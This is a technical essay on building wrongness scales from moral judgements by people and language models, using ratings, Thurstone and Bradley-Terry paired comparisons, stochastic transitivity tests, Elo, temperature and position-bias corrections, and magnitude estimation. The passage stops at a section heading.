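# Measuring Degrees of Wrongness in AI Judgements with Psychophysical Scaling

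## What it means to measure how wrong an act is

Psychophysics is the part of psychology that measures sensation, such as how loud a tone sounds or how heavy a weight feels. Its methods build a scale from simple judgements, such as which of two tones is louder. Psychologists have applied these methods to moral judgement, and researchers now put similar questions to large language models, the AI systems that write text in answer to a prompt. The aim is a wrongness scale, which assigns each act a number showing how wrong a person or model judges it to be.

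Suppose a model rates two acts separately on a scale of five labels. In one, a professor gives a student a bad grade just because he dislikes the student. In the other, a husband blocks his wife from leaving home or seeing other people. The model rates both acts "extremely wrong", the top label, but whenever it has to choose between them, it picks the husband's act as worse. These answers are consistent, because the scale has no higher label for the husband's act.

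The result depends on the method. On a rating scale, both acts get a 4, so the difference is zero. In repeated choices, the judge picks the husband's act as worse every time. This establishes the order but provides little information about the distance, since a judge could be just as consistent about an act that was only slightly worse. The experimenter could also set the professor's act at 10 and ask for a number for the husband's act, with no upper limit. An answer of 60 would be recorded as "six times as wrong", but the experimenter would still have to work out whether that ratio is meaningful.

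Although this model is imaginary, the problem with ratings occurs in practice. According to the table in Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), *Do large language models rank moral values?*, the Americans who originally rated these two acts on a scale from 0 to 4 gave the professor an average of 3.7 and the husband 3.3. In nine experiments in *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime* (2026), people rated a humiliating prank as no less immoral than a war crime involving murder, and sometimes as more immoral. The anomaly disappeared when people judged against an explicit benchmark. The order of the questions can also produce ties. In seven experiments with 6,075 US adults, *Reluctance to Downplay* found that people who judged a worse act before a lesser one often condemned both equally strongly, while people who judged them in the opposite order readily told them apart.

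Models show something similar with money. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose various sums. When each sum appeared in its own prompt, the models often rated even small ones near the end of the scale. Marks and Vollberg fitted a curve on which the rating grows as the amount raised to a power ρ. With ρ = 1, doubling the money doubles the rating. For the two models they studied most closely, ρ was about 0.16 to 0.20, so doubling the money raised the rating by only 12 to 15 per cent. When the same two models saw all the sums in one list, ρ rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, which made the curve close to a straight line. Losing money is not a moral wrong, and moral ratings may behave differently. Still, the distances between ratings of the same sums changed greatly with the way the sums were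 presented, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use ratings to measure how far apart items are.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The usual classification of scales comes from Stevens (1946), *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. A British scientific committee had debated for seven years whether it is possible to measure sensation and ended in disagreement, mainly over what "measurement" means. Stevens proposed calling any assignment of numbers according to rules measurement, then classifying scales by how the numbers can be changed and still serve their purpose.

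Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, made this exact. A transformation is admissible if the new numbers represent the same observations, in the same way, as the old ones did. A statement about the scale then has a clear meaning only if its truth survives every admissible transformation. Take a lie, a theft and an assault, with scale values of 2, 3 and 6:

| Scale | Admissible transformations | What 2, 3, 6 may become | What stays true |
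|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any that keeps the order | 4, 9, 36 (squaring) | the assault is worse than the theft, and the theft worse than the lie |
| Interval | *ax* + *b*, with *a* above zero | 25, 35, 65 (times 10, plus 5) | also: the gap from theft to assault is three times the gap from lie to theft |
| Ratio | *ax*, with *a* above zero | 20, 30, 60 (times 10) | also: the assault is three times as wrong as the lie |

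Squaring scores of 2, 3 and 6 keeps their ranking but changes the proportions of the gaps between them, which go from 1 and 3 to 5 and 27. Multiplying the original scores by ten and adding five keeps the gaps in proportion, but the lie moves from 2 to 25 and the assault from 6 to 65, so the assault's score is now 2.6 times the lie's instead of three times. "Three times as wrong" therefore has no fixed meaning on an interval scale. Similarly, 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. An interval scale of wrongness also doesn't establish the zero point at which acts stop being wrong.

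For many purposes, it is enough to know the gaps in wrongness between acts. For example, a judge who wants to keep expected wrongness low might have to choose between a certain minor wrong and a one-in-ten risk of a serious one. The minor wrong is the better choice only if the gap between a harmless act and the minor wrong is less than a tenth of the gap between that harmless act and the serious wrong. We can check this with an interval scale but not with a ranking, however confident the judge is in the ranking.

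Suppes and Zinnes argue that a scale's type follows from how its numbers represent the observations, so an experimenter can't simply declare that a scale is an interval scale or work out its type from the numbers alone. They also warn about instruments that give direct readings nobody has justified. A shopper trusts a kitchen scale because someone has checked its pointer against known weights. Psychologists often use questionnaires without a comparable check, and prompting a model for a number from 0 to 4 also lacks one.

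Average ratings can mislead if the labels give only an order. Suppose a model rates two disloyal acts 4 and 1, and two unfair acts 2 and 2. Disloyalty has the higher mean, 2.5 against 2. But recoding "somewhat wrong" from 2 to 2.9 keeps the labels in the same order and gives unfairness the higher mean, 2.9 against 2.5. Stevens thought that averages of ordinal data are wrong to the extent that the steps between labels are unequal, though he conceded that researchers who average anyway often get fruitful results.

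### Three ways of asking

With a rating prompt, the judge scores one act at a time by answering a question such as "How wrong is this, from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong)?" *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) uses a prompt of this kind, with "not too wrong", "somewhat wrong" and "very wrong" as the labels in between. Rating a hundred acts takes only a hundred questions, but the judge has to decide what each label covers.

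In paired comparison, the judge sees two acts and answers the question "Which of these two situations is morally worse, 1 or 2?" The method doesn't require rating labels with fixed meanings, and it has no upper limit where the worst acts would receive the same score. The choices alone give at most a ranking. Estimating distances between acts requires an assumption about how the size of a difference in wrongness affects how often one act is chosen over the other, and the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models each provide one. There is some evidence that people have something like a magnitude in mind when they answer. In *Moral severity is represented as a domain general magnitude*, participants compared 20 violations in all possible pairs and decided faster when two violations were further apart in severity. This distance effect also appears when people compare other magnitudes.

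The number of comparisons grows quickly, since *n* acts make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 229 acts, which make 26,106 pairs. They collected about 1,700 choices per model, enough to cover at most one pair in fifteen, and turned them into Elo ratings, scores that go up or down after each comparison. They described two people by one act each and asked which person is morally better, rather than which act is more wrong. This puts virtues and wrongs on one scale, but judging a person is not quite the same as judging an act, since someone could think an act worse without thinking worse of the person who did it.

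In magnitude estimation, the experimenter asks the judge directly for a ratio: "If copying a classmate's exam answers counts as 10, what number would you give to a man who blocks his wife from leaving home?" The judge can answer with any positive number. The 10 is called the modulus, and a simple check is whether replacing it with 100 makes the answers ten times as large. Stevens and others had listeners judge the loudness ratios of pairs of tones, and Stevens thought the result should count as a ratio scale. It is less clear whether wrongness can be measured on a ratio scale, because a judge can always produce a number when asked, even if the ratios between those numbers mean nothing.

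### How a language model gives its answer

A language model works with a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words, parts of words, single characters or numbers. Given a prompt, it assigns every token a probability of coming next. A sampling step then draws one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. If the prompt asks for only "1" or "2", the first token is the whole answer, so an experimenter can read the probabilities of "1" and "2" without sampling.

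Wasson and colleagues did this with five models. They divided the probability of each label by the sum of both, so that the two add up to one. This discarded very little, because the two labels together already held more than 98 per cent of the probability on average in every model. The method needs access to the label probabilities, so they left out Anthropic's Claude, which does not provide them.

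Experiments with people cannot read off a choice probability directly, because someone who would pick the husband's act 80 per cent of the time still gives only one answer per trial. After 25 trials the observed share has a standard error of eight percentage points, and by then the person may well be repeating an answer from memory. Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, had to estimate choice probabilities from repeated trials for each of their 28 participants. With a model, one pass gives the probability without sampling error, but only for that exact prompt, and a different wording may well give a different probability. Wasson and colleagues say that treating a first-token probability as a preference is an assumption.

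First-token probabilities can also help with ratings. Kirgis weighted each score by its probability where the model's provider allowed it, and otherwise averaged ten separate answers. If a model gives "4" a probability of 99 per cent for the husband and 80 per cent for the professor, with the rest on "3", the weighted ratings are 3.99 and 3.80, which breaks the tie in the opening example. But the weighting has the same problem as averages, because it treats the step from "very" to "extremely" as equal to every other step.

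Temperature is a setting that controls how closely the draw follows the probabilities, by dividing the log-odds between any two tokens. At temperature 1, a model that gives "2" a probability of 0.6 will answer "2" six times in ten. At 0.5, the odds rise from 1.5 to 2.25, and it answers "2" about 69 per cent of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, the share approaches 100 per cent. So if the model that picked the husband every time was run at temperature zero, it may have had only a slight preference for that answer.

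Many models can also write out reasoning before they answer. The probability of the final "1" or "2" then depends on that reasoning, which varies randomly from run to run. To estimate the overall choice probability, an experimenter has to run the model repeatedly and average the results, much as with people. Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off for this reason. They note that models sometimes reach different conclusions when they reason first, so results from immediate answers may not hold for answers given after reasoning.

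Models can also show position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of where it appears in the prompt. Suppose a model gives the husband's act 0.95 when it comes first and 0.65 when it comes second. The average of 0.80 is a reasonable summary, but the gap of 0.30 is due to the order. Zhang and colleagues put the options in random order, which stops the bias from systematically favouring any act but leaves it in the data as noise. Wasson and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and analysed each order separately, so they could see how much of a result depended on the order.

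### The Moral Foundations Vignettes

The professor and the husband both come from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, a set of 132 one-sentence scenes that psychologists published in 2015 and that several of the experiments with models draw on. The set is based on moral foundations theory, which groups moral intuitions into a handful of kinds. Each moral scene shows a breach of one kind, which may be care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity or liberty. Other scenes show someone breaking only a social convention, such as drinking coffee with a spoon. Every scene begins "You see" and is 14 to 17 words long, and about 30 people rated how wrong the act was. The psychologists kept a scene only if at least 60 per cent of respondents matched it to the intended kind.

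The uniform format helps with scaling, because differences in length or style are less likely to be mistaken for differences in wrongness. But the scenes show wrongs that someone might witness in ordinary life, such as cheating in a marathon or ignoring a curfew, so they can't show where a model would place a massacre. Zhang and colleagues took 94 of their acts from the set and added 80 acts of extreme virtue or extreme wrongdoing. The human ratings are also limited, since they come from Americans aged 18 to 40. The scenes have been public for more than a decade, so they may be in a model's training data.

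### The questions at stake

The basic question is whether a model's answers are consistent enough to recover an interval scale, or whether the numbers would only reflect the assumptions of whoever fitted them. If such a scale exists, it still has to improve on plain ratings by enough to justify the extra prompts. Comparing all 132 vignettes in pairs, in both orders, takes 17,292 prompts, while rating them takes 132. Some models will also fail the consistency tests, for example by judging A worse than B, B worse than C and C worse than A, or by changing their answer when the two options swap places. These failures leave open whether the model has no settled view of which act is worse, or has one that this way of asking fails to bring out.

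## How paired comparisons yield a scale, and when its intervals mean something

Paired comparisons can show how far apart two acts are in wrongness because judges are not perfectly consistent. If someone always judges a murder worse than a parking offence but judges a theft worse than a lie only 60 per cent of the time, the theft and the lie are presumably closer together. The Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models each give a formula linking the distance between two acts to the probability of each choice. Below, *P*(A,B) is the probability that a judge who must choose the worse of acts A and B chooses A, and *s*(A) is the scale value of A.

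### The Thurstone model

Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the fact that people comparing the same two things give different answers on different occasions. He inferred that a thing makes a slightly different impression each time. His examples were weights, handwriting and children's drawings. He also applied the method to the seriousness of offences, as *The Measurement of Value* mentions.

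Applied to wrongness, the model treats each act's felt wrongness as a quantity that varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution. The mean of the distribution is the act's scale value, and the act with the larger momentary value wins the comparison. In the simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, every act has the same standard deviation σ. If the two acts also fluctuate independently, the difference between their momentary values is normal too, with mean *s*(A) − *s*(B) and variance σ² + σ² = 2σ². The judge names A whenever this difference is above zero, so

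*P*(A,B) = Φ((*s*(A) − *s*(B)) / (σ√2))

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. An experimenter observes the choices and wants the distance, so the formula has to run backwards. With σ as the unit,

*s*(A) − *s*(B) = √2 × *z*

where *z* is the point at which Φ(*z*) equals the observed share. A share of 50 per cent gives a distance of 0, 73 per cent gives 0.87 and 90 per cent gives 1.81.

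The normal curve is partly a matter of definition. Thurstone called the scale an artificial construct and spaced it so that the fluctuations come out normal. But he also said this definition would fail if the spacing changed depending on which act served as the standard for comparing the others.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model uses odds. If a judge names A three times in four, the odds are 3 to 1 and the log-odds are ln 3, or 1.10. The model sets the log-odds equal to the difference between the scale values:

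ln(*P*(A,B) / *P*(B,A)) = *s*(A) − *s*(B)

This is the same as *P*(A,B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*s*(B) − *s*(A))). Bradley and Terry published the model in 1952, but Zermelo had described it in 1928 in work on chess. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than twenty ways of arriving at it.

One of them starts from the single requirement that log-odds add up. If *L*(A,B) is the log-odds of naming A over B, this means that *L*(A,B) + *L*(B,C) = *L*(A,C) for any three acts. If we choose some act R as a reference and define *s*(A) as *L*(A,R), the requirement gives *L*(A,B) = *L*(A,R) + *L*(R,B). Since *L*(R,B) = −*L*(B,R), this equals *s*(A) − *s*(B), which is the Bradley-Terry model. The model is therefore equivalent to the requirement, and finding that log-odds don't add up would refute the model.

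Thurstone's model assumes that the momentary values follow a normal distribution. If they instead follow a skewed distribution called an extreme value distribution, the result is the Bradley-Terry formula. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually give very similar fitted results.

Suppose a judge names A over B 73 per cent of the time, and B over C equally often. The log-odds of 0.73 are 0.99, so the Bradley-Terry model puts A 1.99 above C and predicts that the judge will name A over C with a probability of 0.88. In the Thurstone model, 0.73 corresponds to *z* = 0.613, and doubling this gives a probability of 0.89. The difference between these predictions would exceed two standard errors only after about 4,000 trials.

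Now suppose that the judge names A over C only 75 per cent of the time. The order is still A, B, C, but the direct comparison puts A 1.10 above C, while adding the two steps puts it 1.99 above. The Thurstone distances conflict in the same way, at 0.95 and 1.73. Under either model, the data give no single distance between A and C, so they no longer support a statement such as "the gap from A to C is twice the gap from A to B".

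### Fitting the values

With more than a few acts, no set of scale values will fit all the comparisons exactly, so the experimenter looks for the set that fits best. The usual method is maximum likelihood. For any proposed set of values, the model gives a probability for each recorded choice, and the likelihood is the product of these probabilities. The method selects the values with the highest likelihood.

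For Bradley-Terry this leads to a simple rule. As Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, explain, the best values are those at which each act's expected number of wins equals its actual number. They also describe an easy way to find them, which Ford published in 1957. Write π(A) for exp(*s*(A)) and *n*(A,B) for the number of times A met B. Start with any positive numbers and keep replacing each π(A) with

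(wins of A) / (the sum over all other acts B of *n*(A,B) / (π(A) + π(B)))

until the numbers stop changing.

The procedure also returns scale values when the model is wrong. For the judge with shares of 0.73, 0.73 and 0.75, and equally many trials per pair, the procedure spaces the three acts evenly, 0.72 apart. These values imply shares of 0.67, 0.67 and 0.81, none of which matches the data. The mismatch isn't visible in the scale values alone, so the experimenter has to compare the fitted shares with the observed ones before interpreting the distances.

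Circular answers may not show up in a Bradley-Terry scale. With a fixed set of comparisons, the fitted values depend only on how many times each act won, not on which acts it beat. Suppose one judge always picks A over B, B over C and C over A, while another tosses a coin every time. After 100 comparisons of each pair, every act has 100 wins with the circular judge and about 100 with the coin-tosser. The fit therefore gives the three acts equal values for the circular judge and nearly equal values for the coin-tosser, even though the circular judge is completely predictable and the coin-tosser is random.

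The fitted values are unique only up to an added constant, because the model uses only their differences. Experimenters usually fix this constant by setting one act to zero or making the values sum to zero. Even then, a unique finite answer exists only if the acts cannot be split into two groups such that the acts in one group won every comparison against the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates this condition, also due to Ford, as a property of a network in which an arrow runs from each act to every act it has beaten at least once. It must be possible to get from any act to any other by following the arrows.

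The scale measures gaps in wrongness in units of the judge's own inconsistency. *A Mental Unit of Measurement* describes the spread of a judge's impressions of one stimulus as the natural unit for psychological measurement. So if two judges see the same differences in wrongness but one fluctuates twice as much, that judge's gaps come out half as large. The ratios between gaps can therefore be compared across judges, but the sizes of the gaps can be compared only if the judges are equally noisy.

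### Conditions for an order, a score and intervals

Some conditions on the choice probabilities can be checked without fitting a model, and they differ in how much they support. Suppose a judge names A over B with probability 0.6 and B over C with probability 0.8. The conditions then restrict *P*(A,C) as follows:

| Condition | What *P*(A,C) must be | What the condition supports |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 0.50 | an order |
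| Moderate stochastic transitivity | above 0.60 | an order in which some pairs are harder to compare than others |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 0.80 | a single underlying score |
| Additive log-odds (Bradley-Terry) | 0.857 | intervals |
| Additive *z* values (Thurstone, equal variances) | 0.863 | intervals |

Paired comparisons give an order of acts exactly when they satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) state in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* that this condition holds if and only if the acts can be numbered so that, in every pair, the act with the higher number wins at least half the time. The condition allows probabilities that would be odd if the numbers also measured how far apart the acts are. For example, a judge could choose A over B and B over C 95 per cent of the time, but choose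 A over C only 51 per cent of the time.

Ryan (2016), in *Representation of Binary Choice Probabilities. Part I*, proves that strong stochastic transitivity holds for a finite list of acts exactly when each act can be given a single score that meets two conditions. The scores of the two acts being compared must determine the choice probability, and a higher score for A must never make the judge less likely to name A. These scores are only ordinal, because Ryan also shows that if one set of scores works, any transformation that keeps their order works too, with a matching change in the rule that turns scores into probabilities.

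For the intervals to mean something, the probability must depend on the difference between the scores. Additive log-odds guarantee this, but they also fix the shape of the curve that converts differences to probabilities. Ryan (2017), in *Uncertainty and binary stochastic choice*, credits Debreu (1958) with a simple set of conditions that are sufficient for the probability to depend on score differences and that leave the shape open. The main one, the quadruple condition, requires that for any four acts, *P*(A,B) is at least *P*(C,D) if and only if *P*(A,C) is at least *P*(B,D). Any model based on differences has to satisfy it, because *s*(A) − *s*(B) ≥ *s*(C) − *s*(D) can be rearranged as *s*(A) − *s*(C) ≥ *s*(B) − *s*(D).

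A judge can pass the strong condition and fail this one. Suppose the acts run from A, the worst, to D. The judge picks A over B as the worse act with probability 0.70, B over C with 0.65, C over D with 0.60, A over C with 0.75, B over D with 0.80 and A over D with 0.85. The step from A to B seems larger than the step from C to D, since 0.70 is more than 0.60. Adding the step from B to C to each should leave A and C further apart than B and D. But the judge separates B and D more reliably, 0.80 against 0.75, so no set of distances can fit these probabilities.

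The quadruple condition also implies that testing whether any curve from distance to choice share fits a judge takes at least four acts. The judge with shares of 0.73, 0.73 and 0.75 contradicts both Bradley-Terry and Thurstone, but a curve that rises to 0.73 at a distance of 1 and only to 0.75 at a distance of 2 would fit perfectly. For a full interval scale, Debreu also required a set of acts rich enough that another act can always fill a gap between two probabilities. A list of 132 vignettes can only approximate this, so the spacing is not fully determined unless the experimenter assumes a particular curve.

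### Acts that are harder to judge

Case V assumes that felt wrongness fluctuates by the same amount for every act, which is doubtful for moral judgements. Most people know what they think of a mugging, but may be unsure how wrong it is for a doctor to lie to spare a patient distress.

In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone worked out what happens when the fluctuations differ in size. In one example with three specimens of handwriting, B has one and a half times the spread of A, and C has one and a half times the spread of B. Judges prefer B to A 71 per cent of the time and C to B equally often, yet the gap from B to C is one and a half times the gap from A to B. A Case V or Bradley-Terry fit to those two comparisons would give two equal gaps.

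Unequal spreads can also violate the strong condition. Let a white lie have a scale value of 0 and a spread of 1, and let a mugging have a value of 2 and a spread of 1. A third act, the doctor's lie, also has a mean of 2 but a spread of 3, because the judge's view of it swings widely. With independent fluctuations, the formula divides the difference in means by the square root of the summed variances:

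- mugging over white lie: Φ(2/√2) = 0.92
- doctor's lie over white lie: Φ(2/√10) = 0.74
- doctor's lie over mugging: Φ(0) = 0.50

The judge picks the doctor's lie as worse than the mugging half the time, and the mugging as worse than the white lie 92 per cent of the time. The strong condition therefore requires the judge to pick the doctor's lie as worse than the white lie at least 92 per cent of the time, but it does so only 74 per cent of the time.

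The Thurstone model satisfies moderate transitivity however widely the spreads vary. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) proves that moderate transitivity holds exactly when the choice probability depends on the difference in value divided by a measure of how unlike the two options are, provided this measure behaves like a distance. Thurstone's model has this form, even when the fluctuations of different acts are correlated. The paper also shows the effect of dissimilarity in an experiment in which prison inmates picked the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others of equal area. The inmates chose it 85 per cent of the time when the smaller rectangle had a similar shape and 67 per cent of the time when the shape was different.

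The problem with the rectangles is a general one, because paired comparisons measure how easily a judge can tell two acts apart. A judge will always say that stealing £110 is worse than stealing £100 from the same person, although the difference in wrongness is tiny. The same judge might be unsure whether either theft is worse than betraying a friend's secret. Ryan (2016) notes that models based on differences can't explain such certainty when one option is plainly ahead of another on the same dimension, and that experimenters often leave out such pairs. In a set of moral scenes, that means avoiding pairs that differ only in the amount of harm.

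An interval scale is still possible when the strong condition fails. In the example of the doctor's lie, the means of 0, 2 and 2 are valid scale values, and an experimenter could recover them by estimating a separate spread for each act, though this takes more data. With *n* acts there are 2*n* − 2 unknowns, so four acts have six unknowns and six pairs, leaving none to check the model. Five acts have eight unknowns and ten pairs, leaving two. Part of Thurstone's *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* gives a criterion for deciding whether a set of data needs unequal spreads.

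### Mixtures of orderings

A judge might also have several complete rankings and draw one of them each time. Take a cruel act, a betrayal and a case of cheating, and a judge who thinks about harm, loyalty or fairness with equal probability:

| What the judge thinks about | Worst | Middle | Least bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | cruelty | betrayal | cheating |
| Loyalty | betrayal | cheating | cruelty |
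| Fairness | cheating | cruelty | betrayal |

Two of the three rankings put cruelty above betrayal, two put betrayal above cheating, and two put cheating above cruelty, so the judge makes each of these choices with a probability of two thirds. Although each ranking is consistent, these probabilities violate even weak stochastic transitivity. They therefore give no overall order of the three wrongs, and no distances between them.

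A mixture of rankings still limits how low *P*(A,C) can be. At least *P*(A,B) + *P*(B,C) − 1 of the rankings place A above B and B above C. Those rankings must also place A above C, so *P*(A,C) can't be lower than that. Song and colleagues give this inequality, along with the basic rules of probability, as a complete test for up to five options. Passing this test doesn't imply weak transitivity, and weak transitivity doesn't imply passing it. If *P*(A,B) and *P*(B,C) are both 0.73, a mixture allows *P*(A,C) to fall to 0.46, which violates weak transitivity. If both are 0.9, a mixture requires *P*(A,C) to be at least 0.8, so a judge with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 satisfies weak transitivity but cannot be a mixture.

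Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) propose that language models behave like this in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. Their model gives each ordering its own set of Bradley-Terry values and chooses between the sets at random. They argue partly from the fact that the choices break the strong condition, which no single score could do if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every item. That reasoning is correct, but a single Thurstone scale with unequal spreads can break the strong condition too, so the violations alone don't show that there are several orderings. A clear failure of the moderate or weak condition would be stronger evidence, because unequal spreads cannot produce it.

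A mixture of orderings can be compatible with a single scale. In Thurstone's model, the momentary values on any one occasion put all the acts in some order, so a Thurstone judge is also a mixture of orderings. Whether a single scale fits depends on whether the orderings scatter around one central ranking or form separate clusters. Thurstone saw the same difficulty when he extended his method from one judge to a group, and he considered the extension safe as long as prejudices about particular features of the specimens did not split the group.

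### Judges that always give the same answer

Both models estimate distances from a judge's inconsistency, so they can't produce finite distances for a perfectly consistent judge. Suppose a judge rates A worse than B in all 25 trials. In the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 5 gives each answer a probability of 0.993, and a gap of 10 gives it 0.99995. A larger gap always makes the data more probable, so no finite gap fits best. If a judge is this consistent about all pairs and the choices contain no cycles, the data give a complete ranking, but the fitted gaps are all infinite. Butler and Whelan also cover partial consistency. For example, a judge might waver among petty wrongs and among atrocities but never rate a petty wrong worse than an atrocity. The distances within each group are then finite, but the distance between the groups is infinite.

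Software may report finite numbers anyway. One common remedy is a prior, an assumption that the values are probably not far from zero. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, prove that a normal prior always gives a unique, finite set of scores. But with a perfectly consistent judge, the prior also determines the distances. If the judge compares three acts once per pair and ranks them consistently in the order A, B, C, a prior with a standard deviation of 1 puts neighbouring acts 0.59 apart, while a standard deviation of 10 puts them 3.4 apart. Because the scores depend only on the number of wins, any two consistent judges who face every pair equally often get the same set of values, whether their acts range from a lie to a massacre or from one lie to a slightly bigger one.

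Elo ratings have the same problem in a less visible form. In the usual chess version, every act starts with the same rating, say 1500. Before each comparison, a formula gives the expected probability that A wins:

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*(B) − *R*(A))/400))

If A wins, its rating rises by *K*(1 − *E*) and B's falls by the same amount, where *K* is a constant such as 32. If the judge chooses A with probability *P*, A's rating changes by *K*(*P* − *E*) on average, which is zero only when *E*, the probability predicted from the ratings, equals *P*. If the judge's choices vary between repeats and fit the Bradley-Terry model, the ratings therefore move towards the Bradley-Terry values, on a scale of about 174 points per unit of log-odds, and then fluctuate around them.

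If a judge always names A, *E* never reaches 1, so the gap keeps growing. The gap is 32 points after one comparison and 221 after ten. With *K* = 16, it would be 16 after one. The judge's view of the acts is the same in all three cases, so the gaps differ only because of *K* and the number of comparisons.

The schedule of comparisons can even produce a ranking that contradicts the judge's answers. After those ten comparisons, A is rated about 1610 and B 1390. Now the judge compares B with a new act, C, which starts at 1500, and says B is worse. B rises to 1410 and C falls to 1479, so C is still rated as worse than B. Choosing pairs at random makes such a lopsided schedule unlikely, but with few comparisons the ratings still depend heavily on chance. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, each act was in only about 15 comparisons.

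When a language model gives the same answer every time, an experimenter can often get around this problem by reading the probability of the answer's first token. These probabilities give finite distances, but close to certainty the distances depend heavily on whether the scale uses the Bradley-Terry or the Thurstone model. The gap for a probability of 0.99 is 4.6 times the gap for 0.73 in Bradley-Terry, and 3.8 times in Thurstone. For 0.999, the ratios are 6.9 and 5.0. A set of acts is easier to scale if it includes neighbouring acts for which the language model's probabilities are close to 0.5, because the large distances are then sums of smaller ones.

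### How temperature changes the scale

Temperature divides the log-odds between the answers "1" and "2", so changing it multiplies the log-odds for every pair of acts by the same constant. If the log-odds equal *s*(A) − *s*(B) at temperature 1, they equal 2*s*(A) − 2*s*(B) at temperature 0.5, so a probability of 0.73 becomes 0.88, and 0.88 becomes 0.98. All distances on a Bradley-Terry scale double, but their proportions stay the same. A wider spread of values therefore doesn't show that one model judges moral differences to be larger than another does, since a lower temperature could also produce it.

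Changing the temperature also preserves weak, moderate and strong transitivity, since it never reverses which of two probabilities is larger. But it may break the fit to the Thurstone model. Probabilities of 0.73, 0.73 and 0.89 fit that model at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 they become 0.880, 0.880 and 0.985, but the Thurstone model now requires the last one to be 0.991. The result of the test for mixtures can change too. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5 pass, since a mixture only requires the last one to be at least 0.4. Halving the temperature turns these into 0.84, 0.84 and 0.5, which fail because the minimum is now 0.69.

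All this applies to a model that answers immediately. If the model reasons first, temperature also affects the reasoning it writes, so halving the temperature doesn't necessarily double the log-odds.

### Removing position bias

The simplest way to model position bias is to add a constant *b* to the log-odds of whichever act comes first. Butler and Whelan describe the same adjustment for home advantage in sport, where it multiplies the odds, and Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, builds a similar shift into a Bradley-Terry model for language models. The log-odds of naming A are then

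*s*(A) − *s*(B) + *b* when A comes first, and
*s*(A) − *s*(B) − *b* when A comes second.

The average of the two is *s*(A) − *s*(B), so the bias cancels. Averaging the probabilities doesn't cancel it. In the earlier example, the husband's act had probabilities of 0.95 and 0.65 in the two positions. The corresponding log-odds are 2.94 and 0.62, and their average is 1.78, which corresponds to a probability of 0.86. The average of the probabilities is 0.80, which has log-odds of only 1.39, so averaging the probabilities shrinks the distance by more than a fifth.

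It also distorts the proportions. With the same bias, a true distance of 1 shrinks to 0.75 and a true distance of 4 shrinks to 3.46, so the larger distance looks 4.6 times as large as the smaller one instead of 4 times. The loss can be greater at temperature zero. If a model picks act A over act B with probability 0.99 when A comes first and 0.45 when A comes second, then at temperature zero it will pick whichever act comes first both times. This looks like a tie, although the averaged log-odds correspond to a probability of 0.90 for A.

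Whether this correction is right depends on how the bias works. Any two log-odds have an average, so the calculation gives an answer even when the correction is wrong. Suppose instead that the model ignores the content in some fraction of cases and picks the first option. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.65 would then mean that it does so 30 per cent of the time. In the remaining 70 per cent, it would name the husband's act with a probability of 0.65/0.70, or 0.93. So the same two probabilities can give a corrected value of 0.86 or 0.93, depending on how the bias works.

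An experimenter can tell these explanations apart by running many pairs in both orders. If the bias is a constant shift, the log-odds in the two orders differ by 2*b* for every pair. If the model sometimes ignores the content, the probabilities differ by a constant amount instead.

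## How magnitude estimation yields a scale, and how to check it

A judge who answers each paired comparison the same way every time provides an order but no distances. In magnitude estimation the judge states ratios directly, so even a perfectly consistent judge gives usable numbers. But the method assumes that the judge can perceive ratios of wrongness, and that the word "five" in an answer stands for the number five. Psychologists have disputed both assumptions for decades, mostly for loudness and brightness, and many of their tests also work for wrongness.

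### The method and the power law

Stevens (1958), in *Problems and Methods of Psychophysics*, also describes a version of magnitude estimation in which observers choose the modulus themselves. In the reverse task, magnitude production, the experimenter names a ratio and the observer adjusts the stimulus to match it, for example by turning up a tone until it sounds twice as loud as another.

With loudness, brightness, heaviness and similar sensations, Stevens found that equal ratios between stimuli produce equal ratios between sensations. This makes the sensation a power function of the stimulus:

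ψ = *k* × *I*^α

Here *I* is the physical intensity, ψ is the reported magnitude, *k* depends on the modulus, and the exponent α shows how fast the sensation grows with intensity. In a table of exponents from Appalachian State University, α is 1.0 for the length of a line, 0.33 for the brightness of a patch of light in the dark and 1.45 for heaviness. Doubling the length of a line therefore makes it look twice as long. Doubling the light makes the patch look 1.26 times as bright, and doubling a weight makes it feel 2.7 times as heavy. On a graph with logarithms on both axes, a power function is a straight line with slope α, and changing the modulus moves the line up or down without changing its slope.

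Most wrongs have no physical intensity, but some vary with a measurable quantity, such as the sum stolen. If the wrongness of theft grew as the sum raised to the power 0.5, stealing £10,000 would be ten times as wrong as stealing £100. *What are we estimating* (2016) notes that power functions seem to fit pooled data better than individual data, so researchers should fit each language model's judgements separately.

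### Why the averages are geometric

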